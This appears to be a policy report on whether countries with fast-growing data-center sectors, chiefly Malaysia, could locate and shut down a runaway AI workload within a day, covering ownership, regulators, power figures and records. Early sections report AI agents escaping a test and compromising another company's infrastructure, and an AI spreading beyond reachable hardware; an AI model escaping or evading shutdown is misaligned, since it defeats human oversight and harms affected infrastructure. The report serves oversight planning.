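# Regulatory and incident-response capacity in countries with fast-growing data-center sectors

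## What a government needs in order to stop a data center

A data center is a building that houses servers and their power, cooling and network equipment. Several on one site form a campus. Some now hold mostly AI chips, the processors (usually GPUs) that companies use to train and run AI models. The host country is the country where the building stands. Its police and courts have authority over the building, and its electricity grid connects to it, even when every company using the computing is abroad. In an emergency involving an AI system, other governments may therefore need the host country to switch something off.

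In a hypothetical reference case, a foreign government asks the host government to stop an AI workload within a day. The workload is a set of programs running on many servers. Its operator, a company in the foreign country, has lost control of it and has tried and failed to stop it. The workload runs in one rented hall of a data center that also serves a hospital group and several banks.

The reference case is invented, but parts of it have happened. *The Law of Stop* (Perez 2026) recounts how some 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that act over many steps with little supervision) got out of a test in July 2026 and compromised the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only four days later. The host government in the reference case has an easier task, because somebody abroad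 has already done the tracing.

There are reasons to choose one day, though it is a round number. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that a developer's loss of control should trigger international escalation immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm, much as a single case of smallpox does under World Health Organization rules. They reason that the time to intervene is short, the harm may be severe and irreversible, and no single party can see both the cause and the damage. A foreign government also might not learn of the problem until it is a day old, because California law gives a developer 24 hours to disclose an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

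### From warning to restart

The response breaks down into seven steps.

1. Know that the facility exists. The warning may contain only a company name or an IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet), and someone has to match it to a building. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, treat this as a precondition: authorities can't inspect or shut down hardware they can't locate.
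2. Identify the tenant and the end user, that is, the company renting the hall and the customer whose programs run there.
3. Enter the building, or obtain its records without entering: the lease, the floor plan, the list of who has which racks.
4. Issue a shutdown order, a legally binding instruction to stop the facility or one tenant's equipment in it. The order has to go to somebody who is able to obey it.
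5. Cut the power or the network. Cutting the network isolates the workload but leaves it running. Cutting the power stops it in that hall, though Perez warns that this may corrupt the logs investigators need, and it does nothing about messages and payments already sent.
6. Confirm the stop. Someone checks that the right machines are off and that the workload has not started again elsewhere. On Perez's reading, the EU's AI Act obliges nobody to do this.
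7. Restore the other customers without restarting the workload. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that authorities who lift containment before they have eliminated the threat are back where they began.

In practice, the steps overlap. Officials may need the owner's records before they can name the tenant, and a cooperative owner might cut power to the hall after a phone call, before the government issues an order. A government can also skip most of the steps by disconnecting the whole site, but that takes the hospital group and the banks offline too. Officials need to know more about the building to shut down a smaller part of it.

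A government also has to decide whether the warning is genuine. Perez points out that stop commands need authentication, because a system that obeys any plausible request is easy to hijack. Governments face a similar risk, since a forged warning would be an easy way to take a competitor's data center offline. Checking the warning uses up part of the day.

### Owner, tenant and end user

The owner of a data center owns the building. The tenant rents space in it and runs servers there. The end user is the customer, often abroad, who uses the computing. According to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026), the New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese firm Alibaba in a YTL data center in Johor, Malaysia. On that account, YTL is the owner, Speedmatrix the tenant and Alibaba the end user.

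A data center's owner, its tenant and the end user typically know and control different things. The owner knows how much power a hall draws and who has a door pass, and can cut the power at the breakers, but usually can't see what the servers are computing. The tenant's administrators know which customer uses which machines and can often shut them down remotely. The end user knows what the programs are for and can normally end them with a command.

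The fastest stop tends to come from whoever most directly controls the software, who may be far from the data center. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez notes that the company carried out the halt itself, and cites a press report that it had 90 minutes to comply. The US government could order the developer to act, while a country that only hosted some of the servers would have had to ask.

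In the reference case, the end user's command has already failed. The tenant's administrators are next in line, but they may be in a third country where it is the middle of the night. The owner's on-site staff follow. Their methods are slower and blunter, but they are the people the host country's courts and police can reach. Even if they succeed, they may stop only part of the system. Perez writes that an agent's program and the AI model that directs it ordinarily run on servers belonging to different firms, and that stopping either one leaves the other running.

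### The regulator, the utility and the incident-response team

A sector regulator sets and enforces duties for one industry, and can typically collect information, inspect and impose fines. The UK is setting up this kind of regulation for data centers. In a policy paper, the government proposes to bring those above certain thresholds under its cybersecurity rules for essential services, with the communications regulator Ofcom in charge. It concedes that the sector has had no minimum requirements for cybersecurity or operational resilience. Some of the planned duties are very basic. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13* (2026) records a minister telling a parliamentary committee in February that operators would have to give regulators details such as names and addresses.

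Rules of this kind exist to keep data centers running, so a regulator that has only resilience powers may be unable to order one to shut down. Alex Sobel's amendment to the same UK bill tries to address this by allowing regulations to give a minister "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centers, or of AI systems in them, in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the intended trigger as a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security.

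The electricity utility connects the site to the grid. It knows how much power it has agreed to supply and how much the site is drawing, and it can disconnect the supply. But its control is coarse. A utility generally meters the whole site rather than each tenant, and data centers have batteries and generators to keep the servers running when the grid connection fails. Stopping the servers therefore still requires the cooperation of someone on site. AI law is also unlikely to give officials the authority to order a disconnection. Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, from statutes to company policies, and found none in force that covers a deployment's servers, chips or power supply. Officials who want the utility to act would need to find that authority in electricity law, emergency law or elsewhere.

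A computer security incident response team (CSIRT) helps organizations prevent and handle such incidents. (CERT and CIRT mean much the same.) The Cyber Policy Portal repeats Carnegie Mellon University's comparison of these teams to firefighters, who put out fires and also teach people to prevent them. Unlike firefighters, who can force their way into a locked building, a CSIRT usually has to ask for access.

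*Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (Dominioni and Hinkel, 2025), a brief for the UN's disarmament research institute, draws on interviews and surveys with twelve national incident-response teams, including those of Argentina and Brazil. These teams coordinate responses, issue early warnings, support training and act as the contact point for foreign teams. Where a country has no formal arrangements, its national team relies on other domestic teams to share information voluntarily. The brief recommends laws that strengthen the national team's authority to request that information.

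The brief states that most national CSIRTs operate with "executive authority", but nothing in that list of tasks amounts to authority to close a private building, which goes well beyond authority to coordinate a response. GPPi's *National CSIRTs and Their Role in Computer Security Incident Response* (2015) found that the teams' role and authority vary from country to country, so "advises and does not command" is a starting assumption to check against each country's law. In the reference case, the CSIRT, if the country has one, could still matter a great deal in the first hour, since foreign teams may already know whom to call there. Dominioni and Hinkel report that 87% of states in Asia, 71% in the Americas and 59% in Africa have a national CSIRT.

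### What counts as capacity

To stop a data center, a government needs four things: information, legal power, trained people and speed. Information means knowing the building, the tenant and the end user, or having a reliable way to find out. Legal power means that an identifiable official may enter, demand records and order a stop. The trained people must be able to read a rack diagram, tell one tenant's breaker from another's and confirm that the right machines are off. Speed means being able to do all of this within a day, even on a public holiday. A government can have the other three without speed. For example, if a court takes a week to grant a warrant, officials have the legal power to act but cannot use it in time in the reference case. These four things are different from a country's score in the Global Cybersecurity Index, in which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU),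 a UN agency, rates cybersecurity commitments from 0 to 100.

Perez used two language models to code 1,213 incidents of AI harm and settled some of their disagreements. In 632 of the incidents, nobody stopped the system, and a stop was possible but some necessary element was missing. That element was legal or institutional authority in 506 cases. Of the 35 cases that involved agentic systems, however, 30 lacked the technology. This is weak evidence that the technology would be lacking in the reference case, where the servers are behind a breaker, because 23 of the 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents.

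A government lacks capacity if it would try to stop the workload and fail, and it is unwilling if it could stop the workload but decides not to, perhaps to protect an investor or an ally. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) similarly distinguishes states that cannot track AI hardware from states that refuse to. The two problems need different remedies, since training inspectors won't help if a government refuses to act.

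### What emergency plans assume

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists the conditions under which switching a system off is a sound safeguard: people identify the danger in time, the danger is in components they can reach, and the interruption does not create a greater hazard. Papers on emergency preparedness mostly leave it to "national authorities" to meet such conditions. For a data hall rented abroad, that means the host government.

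Gruetzemacher gives those authorities the most to do. The paper ranks containment measures by severity. The mildest are limited to a single facility, the next class includes shutting down computing clusters or whole cloud regions, and the most extreme shuts down power and other critical infrastructure. Gruetzemacher also wants national regulators to have the authority to order emergency shutdowns across sectors and impose emergency controls on computing. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the plan assumes the AI depends on infrastructure that authorities can access and control, and worries that a clever enough AI may already have spread to consumer devices. The assumption also fails in a country whose officials can't get into a data center within a day.

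Gruetzemacher also observes that an incident with global reach will require either coordination or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty", and then sets geopolitics aside. The reference case assumes coordination. If the host government agrees to help but can't deliver, the foreign government is left to consider violating the host's sovereignty.

Barnett and colleagues call shutting down an AI confined to data centers "relatively technically straightforward", which seems right as engineering. They also rate periodic inspections of data centers as technically ready, while chips that report their own location still lack working prototypes. For now, finding the hardware depends on registers, inspectors and paperwork, and the plan assumes that a government has them.

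A government also needs a standard for deciding when to act. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organization RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response, which leaves officials with no agreed way to judge a warning. They ask governments to track computing resources and developers to prepare rapid containment. Gomez and colleagues offer a framework for judging incidents, but when they applied it to ten real ones, the one they classed as loss of control was rated "alert", which calls for information sharing or support, rather than "escalate".

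### Why these countries

Malaysia, Indonesia, Kenya and several Latin American countries are approving or courting large data centers, many of them foreign-owned or used from abroad. Like the host in the reference case, their governments can reach the building but perhaps not the tenant or end user. Malaysia has drawn nearly US$100 billion of data-center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and is still working out its powers. In November the government was considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Later that month Malaysia advised operators not to host or serve seven firms on a US blacklist, including Singapore-based Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with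 US blacklisted firms* (2026).

Countries with fast-growing data-center sectors are also worth examining now because a government can attach conditions to a permit more easily than to a data center that is already running. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centers, which makes it easier to track, and that a wide spread of the hardware might be effectively irreversible.

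Richer countries do not yet offer a complete standard for judging these governments. In 2026, the UK was still debating whether to require operators to give a regulator their addresses. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, says no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.

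## How much is being built, where, and who owns it

The industry measures data centers by electrical power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Malaysia's central bank estimates that a 50 MW data center uses as much electricity as 22,000 households, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). A single project can have different figures for approved power, which the authorities have allowed, contracted power, which the utility has agreed to supply, and operating power, which the facility draws now. News reports often give a figure without specifying which kind it is.

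Operating power matters most in the reference case because only servers that are switched on can run the workload. Approved and contracted power give a rough idea of how many more buildings officials may have to deal with in a few years.

### Malaysia's power figures

Official and utility figures for Malaysian data centers in 2026 range from about 1 GW to 23.5 GW. They mostly describe different stages of the same pipeline.

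| What the figure counts | Power | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Power that data centers actually drew | 1,374 MW | August 2026 |
| Power contracted, apparently for operating data centers only | 2,346 MW | August 2026 |
| Eventual maximum demand of projects with a finished grid connection | 4.5 GW | March 2026 |
| Eventual maximum demand of all projects the utility has secured | 8.3 GW | March 2026 |
| Supply capacity approved | 12.3 GW | August 2026 |
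| Combined maximum demand cited by the trade minister | about 23.5 GW | November 2026 |

The two smallest figures come from Fadillah Yusof, the deputy prime minister and energy minister. *Data centres using just 58.5% of contracted power, says Fadillah* (The Star, 2026) supersedes an older pair of figures that still circulates. *Malaysia’s data centres using only half of approved power, water capacity* (Choy, 2026) gives that older pair as 1,102 MW drawn in April against a "maximum approved demand" of 2,050 MW.

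The government describes both the 2,050 MW and a figure six times as large, 12.3 GW, as "approved." W.Media's *Data centers in Malaysia consume 50% of declared demand; risks stranded assets* (2025) puts the equivalent of the 2,050 MW figure at 1,276 MW in June 2025 and calls it "declared" demand. The 2,050 MW and 1,276 MW figures appear to come from one series, reported under three names, that covers only the power operating data centers have requested so far. The water figures that Fadillah gave alongside the April numbers support this reading, since they were explicitly for operational data centers.

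The figures in the middle of the table come from the national utility, Tenaga Nasional (TNB). By March 2026 it had secured 59 projects and finished connecting 36 of them. TransitionZero, which analyzes energy systems, describes a supply agreement as a prerequisite for starting construction, so the 8.3 GW includes sites that were still empty land. The 4.5 GW is what the connected sites could draw once their owners have filled every hall.

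The 12.3 GW reported in The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026) includes projects that have approval for a power supply but may not have signed for it. The trade minister's 23.5 GW is probably what all approved projects would draw if fully built and filled, including those with no agreed supply. It is a poor guide to how much data-center capacity Malaysia will host, because it exceeds the 22.5 GW that the energy ministry expects the whole country to need in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* (2026).

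Operating power has nonetheless grown fast. It was 405 MW in December 2024, according to TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026), and had more than tripled by August 2026. Focus Malaysia's *Western data centre shift fuels Malaysia’s utility demand* reports that it more than doubled in the year to March 2026, from 485 MW to 1,054 MW. In one week of August, data centers used a record 9.3% of the country's power, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026).

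The energy ministry has lowered its forecast of how much power data centers will need by 2030. In February 2025 it expected 12.9 GW, according to Malay Mail (2025), and by October 2026 it expected 8.39 GW. To reach the lower figure, the load would have to grow by roughly 50% to 70% a year, which is slower than it has been growing.

Longer-range projections disagree. In November the ministry projected that data centers would account for 21% of the 49.8 GW national demand in 2050, or about 10.5 GW, which is less than the supply it has already approved. An earlier official projection, reported in Bernama's *Electricity Consumption Of Data Centres Expected To Surge To 31 Pct*, put their share of electricity use at 31% by 2035. The two projections may cover different areas or measure demand differently, but relying on either would be unwise.

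### Malaysia's project counts

Project counts are less consistent than the power figures. The Star's *Govt to ensure power demands of data centres do not affect other* (2026) reports 117 approved data centers nationwide, worth RM385.7 billion (about US$95 billion). The investment ministry, MITI, counts 60 in Peninsular Malaysia alone, worth RM368.39 billion, between the creation of the government's Data Centre Task Force in 2025 and 1 November 2026. In mid-October, the Digital Ministry counted 27 since the task force began, worth RM225.97 billion, according to The Star's *27 data centre projects worth RM225.97bil approved under task force* (2026). The Vibes' *Liew* (2025) reported 143 approvals between 2021 and June 2025, more than the later nationwide total.

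These figures can't all be counts of the same thing. If MITI's 60 projects were part of the 117, the other 57 would be worth only RM17 billion in total. Yet The Vibes valued just 25 of the projects approved by mid-2025 at RM144.4 billion. The totals would fit only if nearly all of those 25 dated from the task force's first few months. More likely, the ministries differ on whether to count cloud services, separate phases of one campus, or projects that investors have since dropped.

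Astro Awani's *Projek pusat data di Semenanjung catat pelaburan diluluskan RM368.39 bilion* reports that, according to MITI, only four of the 60 data-center projects in Peninsular Malaysia are operating, while 13 are under construction and 43 are still being planned. The government could still attach conditions to most of them before servers are installed.

Counting data centers also overstates how many could hold a large AI workload. Bernama's *Malaysia's Data Centre Boom Tests Net-Zero Ambitions* reports that the research platform Baxtel lists 125 operating in Malaysia, but many of these must be small. *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), from the regional economic surveillance organization AMRO, lists 37 in the Klang Valley around Kuala Lumpur that total 107 MW, an average of under 3 MW each. The 12 it lists in Johor average 33 MW.

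### Why operators reserve power they don't use

Part of the gap between contracted and operating power is normal, because tenants move in over months or years, servers arrive in batches, and few servers run at full load all the time. Similarly, operating data centers used 51.4% of their approved water supply in January 2026, according to Choy.

The wait for a grid connection also encourages operators to reserve power early. A connection normally takes 36 to 48 months, although a fast-track scheme called the Green Lane Pathway can cut that to about 12. A developer that hopes to fill four halls over five years therefore has good reason to reserve power for all four at the start, before a neighbor takes it. Until now, waiting for tenants before reserving power was riskier than reserving it up front.

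Some developers may never have had tenants in mind, since a plot with a power allocation is worth more than one without. Malaysia's Energy Commission compared the power developers requested with their customers' commitments and their actual consumption. *Data centres consume only about half of declared power capacity* (Choy, 2025) reports that the commission concluded some requests were probably "speculative applications". W.Media adds that the authorities revised their projections as a result, which may explain part of the fall in the 2030 forecast.

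When operators reserve more power than they need, the utility has to plan power plants, substations and lines for demand that may never appear, and other customers may end up paying for these stranded assets. Eco-Business' *Data centre boom creates investment risk for Malaysia's power system* notes that some operators commit for shorter periods, which makes it harder to recover the cost of equipment that lasts for decades.

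In response, the Malaysian government will make operators pay for capacity they commit to but do not use, so that they do not tie up allocations unnecessarily, according to The Star's *Data centres must pay for unused power allocations, says Johari* (2026). A developer holding power to resell the land would lose money every month. An honest operator whose halls fill slowly would also pay, and might reserve less at first and apply for more later. Zulkifli (2026), in *Malaysia bakal rangka pasaran elektrik khas pusat data menjelang 2029*, reports that Malaysia also plans a separate wholesale electricity market for large users, including data centers, by 2029 or 2030. According to The Straits Times, this market is meant to protect supply for households and factories.

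Neither measure is about AI emergencies, but the charge could help with one. Billing for it requires a monthly comparison of each site's power use with its commitment. The charge should also make contracted power a better guide to what is running, though the bills would contain no information about a site's tenants.

### Johor

Johor is the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, and most of the boom is there. AMRO's tally gives it 79% of Malaysia's existing data-center capacity and 68% of the planned capacity. (The tally must be somewhat old, because its national total of 505 MW is less than half of what data centers drew in March 2026. The shares are probably more reliable than the amounts.)

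The boom began when Singapore paused approvals for new data centers from 2019 to 2022, after a decade of building had strained its land, water and electricity. Nearby Johor offered cheaper land and affordable power. AsiaOne puts the spillover investment at US$35 billion. Federal policy also helped. The Green Lane Pathway started in August 2023, and AMRO lists tax incentives that let a new digital infrastructure company write off 60% or 100% of its capital spending or pay a reduced income tax rate of 10% or 15%.

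By 2026 Johor had 1,110 MW of live capacity, almost as much as Singapore's 1,118 MW, and a pipeline of 8,542 MW, according to figures from the property consultancy Knight Frank cited by TechRepublic. JLL, another consultancy, puts planned capacity at 7,000 MW, eight times the current level.

Knight Frank also finds that only 0.7% of Johor's rentable capacity is vacant, meaning no tenant has rented it. Tenants can rent a hall long before filling it with servers, so vacancy can be this low even though Malaysian data centers draw only 58.5% of their contracted power. An official who used leases to find busy data centers would therefore include some nearly empty ones.

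The grid may slow data-center growth in Johor. According to Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026), the research firm BMI expects the electricity demand of Johor's data centers to rise from the equivalent of 6% of Peninsular Malaysia's supply in 2026 to 18% by 2031. That increase would equal more than 90% of the additional generation expected on the peninsula in that period. BMI considers local substations and lines a tighter bottleneck than power plants, because major grid projects take five to ten years. According to Hsiao's *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands* (2026), the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie thinks data centers could account for about 40% of Johor's own electricity demand by 2035.

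Local opposition has grown too. AsiaOne describes protests over a complex in southern Johor as the first of their kind in Malaysia. Johor has tightened its vetting since 2024, though mainly over water and energy.

National policy now favors AI data centers, the projects that matter most in the reference case. In February 2026 Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the government had been limiting approvals of non-AI data centers for one to two years because of their electricity and water use, while still prioritizing AI projects. AI computing is therefore likely to make up a larger share of the pipeline than of existing data centers.

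### Who owns Malaysia's data centers

Data-center ownership in Malaysia is unusually mixed. AsiaOne reports that the companies in Johor alone include ZDATA from China, NTT from Japan and Bridge Data Centres, which the US investment firm Bain Capital backs. Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba have also invested there. Microsoft has run a cloud region (a group of data centers that serves one area) near Kuala Lumpur since May 2025 and plans a second in Johor. Google plans to spend US$15 billion on data centers and cloud operations in Malaysia over two years.

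Malaysian companies own some of the biggest projects. YTL Power, whose group owns the Johor data center in the Alibaba case, wants to expand to 2.4 GW, more than all Malaysian data centers combined had under contract in August. Analysts at MBSB Research see getting enough electricity as one of its main challenges (Ahmad Tarmizi, 2026, *YTL Power berdepan cabaran bekalan elektrik bagi perluasan pusat data*).

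Malaysian courts have jurisdiction over a local owner such as YTL, which helps in an emergency. The mix of foreign owners makes a response harder. Chai (2026), in *Behind Malaysia’s Data Centre Boom*, argues that data centers have gone from coveted investments to "risk assets", partly because Malaysia hosts both American and Chinese facilities while US export controls put duties on host countries. A request to stop a Chinese company's servers would have different political consequences depending on whether it came from Washington or Beijing. The export controls may also shrink the pipeline of planned projects. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) identifies projects that depend on Chinese demand as particularly exposed.

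### Kenya

Kenya's best-known AI data center, proposed for Olkaria, has not been built. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, announced a plan for it worth more than US$1 billion. The data center was to run on local geothermal power, start at 100 MW, grow to 1 GW and support a new Microsoft cloud region for East Africa.

Sandy Okoth of Invest Kenya, the investment promotion agency, explains why the G42 project failed in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026). Kenya produces around 3,000 MW, and its peak consumption is about 2,400 MW. Okoth says the project would have consumed more than half the country's power, but 1 GW is a third of production and about 42% of peak demand. That would still have been a very large load for one customer. According to Okoth, the main obstacle was that G42 wanted government guarantees for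 the full expansion, which would have left taxpayers liable for a private investment. The government instead offered policy changes, including cheaper off-peak power and permission for private suppliers to use state transmission lines.

The project may still go ahead. allAfrica reported in June that it "did not proceed", but in September Whitehead (2026) called it Microsoft's "most stalled" African project in *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*, and described the new regional head as a specialist in government relations. That appointment would make sense if Microsoft still hoped for a deal.

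Companies have actually built much less. In September 2026 the US company Digital Realty, which had entered the Kenyan market by buying the local operator iColo, launched a data center called NBO2 in Nairobi. allAfrica's *New NBO2 Data Centre Strengthens Kenya's Bid* (2026) describes a facility for banks, cloud providers and internet companies, with AI among its hoped-for uses. The director general of Kenya's communications regulator attended the launch, so the authorities know where the facility is.

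Kenya has 19 operating data centers, the most in East Africa. A 2025 industry estimate puts the whole region's live load at 30 MW. Malaysia's data centers drew about 45 times that in August 2026. AI chips are correspondingly scarce and expensive. In May 2026, renting an Nvidia H100 cost about US$13.55 an hour in Africa, compared with a global average of US$7.32. Apart from a proposed off-grid site at Mombasa, no project on the scale of Olkaria has replaced it.

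### Indonesia

Jakarta is one of Indonesia's two centers of data-center activity, and 20.5% of its rentable capacity is vacant, according to Knight Frank. A foreign tenant could therefore move into an existing building whose power and cooling suit AI servers. The government would not see this growth in permits for new construction, so it would have to learn of it from the owner or from a jump in the building's electricity use.

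Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore, looks like Johor at an earlier stage of its data-center growth. Firmus Technologies, an Australian company, plans a 360 MW data center there with Nvidia chips. If Firmus completes it, the site could draw about a quarter as much power as all of Malaysia's data centers drew in August 2026. Indonesian officials still have time to decide what they want to know about its customers before it opens.

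### Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay

The Latin American plans below come from company announcements in 2024 and 2025, so their sizes and dates may have changed since.

The closest parallel to Malaysia is in Brazil. In December 2025 TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, announced an investment of more than R$200 billion in a data center near the port of Pecém in Ceará, due to start operating in 2027. Early plans put the first phase at about 300 MW. Omnia, a data-center company owned by the Brazilian investment firm Patria, is developing the site with the wind-power company Casa dos Ventos. If that arrangement holds, the data center will have a local owner, and ByteDance will be both the tenant and the end user. Brazilian officials could then serve an order on a local company, and they would need to identify only one foreign company behind the project.

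An even larger Brazilian proposal is much less certain. Scala Data Centers, which the US investment firm DigitalBridge set up, has proposed an "AI City" in Rio Grande do Sul that could eventually reach 4.75 GW. The first phase would be 54 MW, about 1% of that total.

In Chile, Mexico and Uruguay, the major data-center companies are mostly American cloud providers. Google has run a data center at Quilicura, near Santiago, since 2015. Microsoft opened a Chilean cloud region in 2025, and Amazon has announced a US$4 billion region there. Mexico's cluster is in the state of Querétaro, where Microsoft and Amazon have cloud regions. The US developer CloudHQ announced a US$4.8 billion campus there in September 2025, with a planned power demand of about 900 MW. Uruguay's main project is a US$850 million Google data center in Canelones, outside Montevideo.

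Google, Microsoft and Amazon typically run their own servers, even when they rent the building, and sell computing to customers over the internet. An official in Santiago or Montevideo would have only a few companies to call, but staff in another country would probably control the customer records that identify the end user.

### Where growth has outrun oversight

A dash in the table means a missing figure, not zero. Only Malaysia's row has a recent official measurement of operating power, so comparisons among the other countries are less reliable.

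| Country | Operating power | Pipeline | Main foreign owners and investors | Largest site or plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 1,374 MW (August 2026) | 12.3 GW approved | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Bridge, NTT, ZDATA | YTL Power (Malaysian), 2.4 GW target across its sites |
| Indonesia | — | 360 MW planned in Batam | Firmus | Firmus, Batam, 360 MW planned |
| Kenya | at most 30 MW (2025) | Olkaria, 100 MW to 1 GW, stalled | Digital Realty | Olkaria, if built |
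| Brazil | — | about 300 MW in Ceará; up to 4.75 GW proposed by Scala | DigitalBridge; ByteDance as tenant | Scala's "AI City", 54 MW first phase |
| Chile | — | — | Google, Microsoft, Amazon | — |
| Mexico | — | about 900 MW planned by CloudHQ | Amazon, Microsoft, CloudHQ | CloudHQ, Querétaro, planned |
| Uruguay | — | — | Google | Google, Canelones |

Data centers have grown faster than oversight in Malaysia, chiefly in Johor. The load more than tripled in the 20 months to August, and in November the monitoring law was still a proposal. The existing vetting also has gaps. Fadillah told parliament that every project must pass a comprehensive technical assessment before approval. However, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres* (Alhadjri, 2026) reports that another minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in October that projects sometimes win approval without regard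 to the available water.

Electricity is a partial exception. Malaysian officials can tell parliament how much power the sector draws, though they know much less about what it is for. They identified the suspected speculators by comparing the power requested with the power used.

In Kenya, growth has barely begun. Officials may well lack the powers and training to stop a data center, but the country has 19 sites, most of them small, so they could plausibly phone every owner in an afternoon. The government also bargained hard before construction in the Olkaria talks, although over money and electricity.

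Indonesia and Brazil could move from Kenya's position toward Malaysia's if one or two data centers open. The Ceará data center is due to start operating in 2027, so Brazil has perhaps a year to decide what the center's owner and tenant must disclose and who can order them to stop.

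## Finding data centers and counting their chips

To match a warning to a building, officials would have to search records kept mostly for other purposes, such as promoting investment or billing for electricity. Malaysia appears most often in the last column of the table because most of the public evidence comes from there. Other governments may keep the same records without publicizing them.

| Record | What officials can learn from it | What it leaves out | Where |
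|---|---|---|---|
| Investment approvals | Developer, site, planned size, sometimes tenants | End users, small or old sites | Malaysia; Kenya, at least for the Olkaria proposal |
| Building permits | Address, floor area, backup generators | Equipment that tenants install later | Malaysia |
| Grid connections and meters | Location and load of each large site | Tenants, chips, sites with their own power | Malaysia; probably all, through their utilities |
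| Water accounts | Sites that use a lot of water for cooling | Air-cooled sites | Malaysia |
| Customs records | Shipments of servers, and who imported them | Where the servers went afterward | Malaysia; probably all |
| Operators' declarations | Expected power demand, and chip numbers if the law requires them | Anything the operator conceals | Malaysia (chip numbers only proposed) |
| Satellite images | Large buildings, cooling equipment, construction | Small sites, chips, customers | Malaysia and Indonesia, mapped by outside researchers |

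### Approvals and permits

The Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA) has records of data-center tenants as well as operators. In November 2026, the government checked them for PT Megaspeed International, an Indonesian company that was one of the seven firms on the US blacklist. MITI announced that, according to the records, the company was neither an operator nor a tenant of any data center in Malaysia, as Tan reports. An official in the reference case could presumably look up the company in the warning the same way. However, the Megaspeed result is only weak evidence that the records are complete, because a search for an Indonesian firm would probably have found nothing even if they had large gaps.

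MIDA's records may not cover every building. Tan gives 55 operating data centers in November, far fewer than the 125 that Baxtel lists. Many of the others are probably too small or too old to have needed an investment approval. Few of them could run a large AI workload on their own, but they could still run part of one.

New projects leave more records. In November 2024, Malaysia's government approved planning guidelines that, according to AMRO, standardize site selection, planning permission and "operational control". Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia new data centre framework and GBI tool* (2025) reports that a Data Centre Framework was also due to take effect in October 2025. New data centers also need approval from the Data Centre Task Force, according to W.Media's *Malaysia tightens rules to prevent ‘phantom’ power demand by data centers*. But local planning authorities decide on building permits,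 so a municipal office in Johor may hold the floor plan that officials in Kuala Lumpur need when they receive a warning.

Kenya has so few data centers that a spreadsheet would be enough to list them for now, and the communications regulator could probably compile it in a week. It is less clear what lists officials in Indonesia and the Latin American countries have.

### Electricity and water accounts

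A utility should know where every large data center on its grid is, because each one needs a substantial connection. In Malaysia, W.Media reports, the supply agreement also requires data centers to declare their expected demand year by year instead of locking in the maximum at the start. Officials can compare declared demand with metered use to see which halls are filling up. If a warning left them with several candidate buildings, they could rule out those drawing almost no power.

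Utility records do not separate one tenant's electricity use from another's, and they omit data centers that generate all their own power, as the off-grid site proposed at Mombasa presumably would.

Water accounts can corroborate the electricity data. In Malaysia, the state water operators hold these accounts, according to a press report that TNB republished. Sector-wide water projections are much less useful. *Non-AI data centre investments curbed amid water and electricity concerns* reports that the water regulator projected data centers would need 876 million liters a day by 2025, and puts their power draw in late 2025 at about 603 MW. Those figures imply 60 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, while evaporative cooling typically uses about two. The projection is probably the sum of what developers requested. Individual sites' water bills would be better evidence, but an air-cooled data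 center can run tens of thousands of chips on very little water.

### Customs records

Malaysia controls AI chips more tightly when they leave than when they arrive. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) explains that importing them requires no license. Since July 2025, anyone moving high-performance US chips out of the country has needed a permit. This covers transit and transshipment as well as ordinary exports, according to The Star's *Chipping away at DC confidence* (2025). Analysts at the investment bank MIDF welcomed the narrow scope, saying in the Sarawak Tribune's *Data centre plans survive chip directive* (2025) that the rule does not affect chips that stay in Malaysia.

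Customs officers have enforced the rule at least once. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers with AI chips, worth nearly RM53 million (about US$13 million), that had passed through a free zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport without permits, according to The Star's *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil* (2026).

An official would need import records to estimate how many chips are in the country. Customs evidently has some, because MITI said in November that it was checking with customs whether chips brought into Malaysia had since left. Nobody seems to have been keeping a running count, since the ministry had to ask. Even a complete count would have limited use in the reference case, because servers can move from one hall to another without crossing a border.

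The other countries don't fabricate advanced AI chips either, so their customs services should have import declarations too. Customs codes often group AI servers with ordinary computers, so officials may have to read the invoices to tell them apart.

### Malaysia's proposed monitoring law

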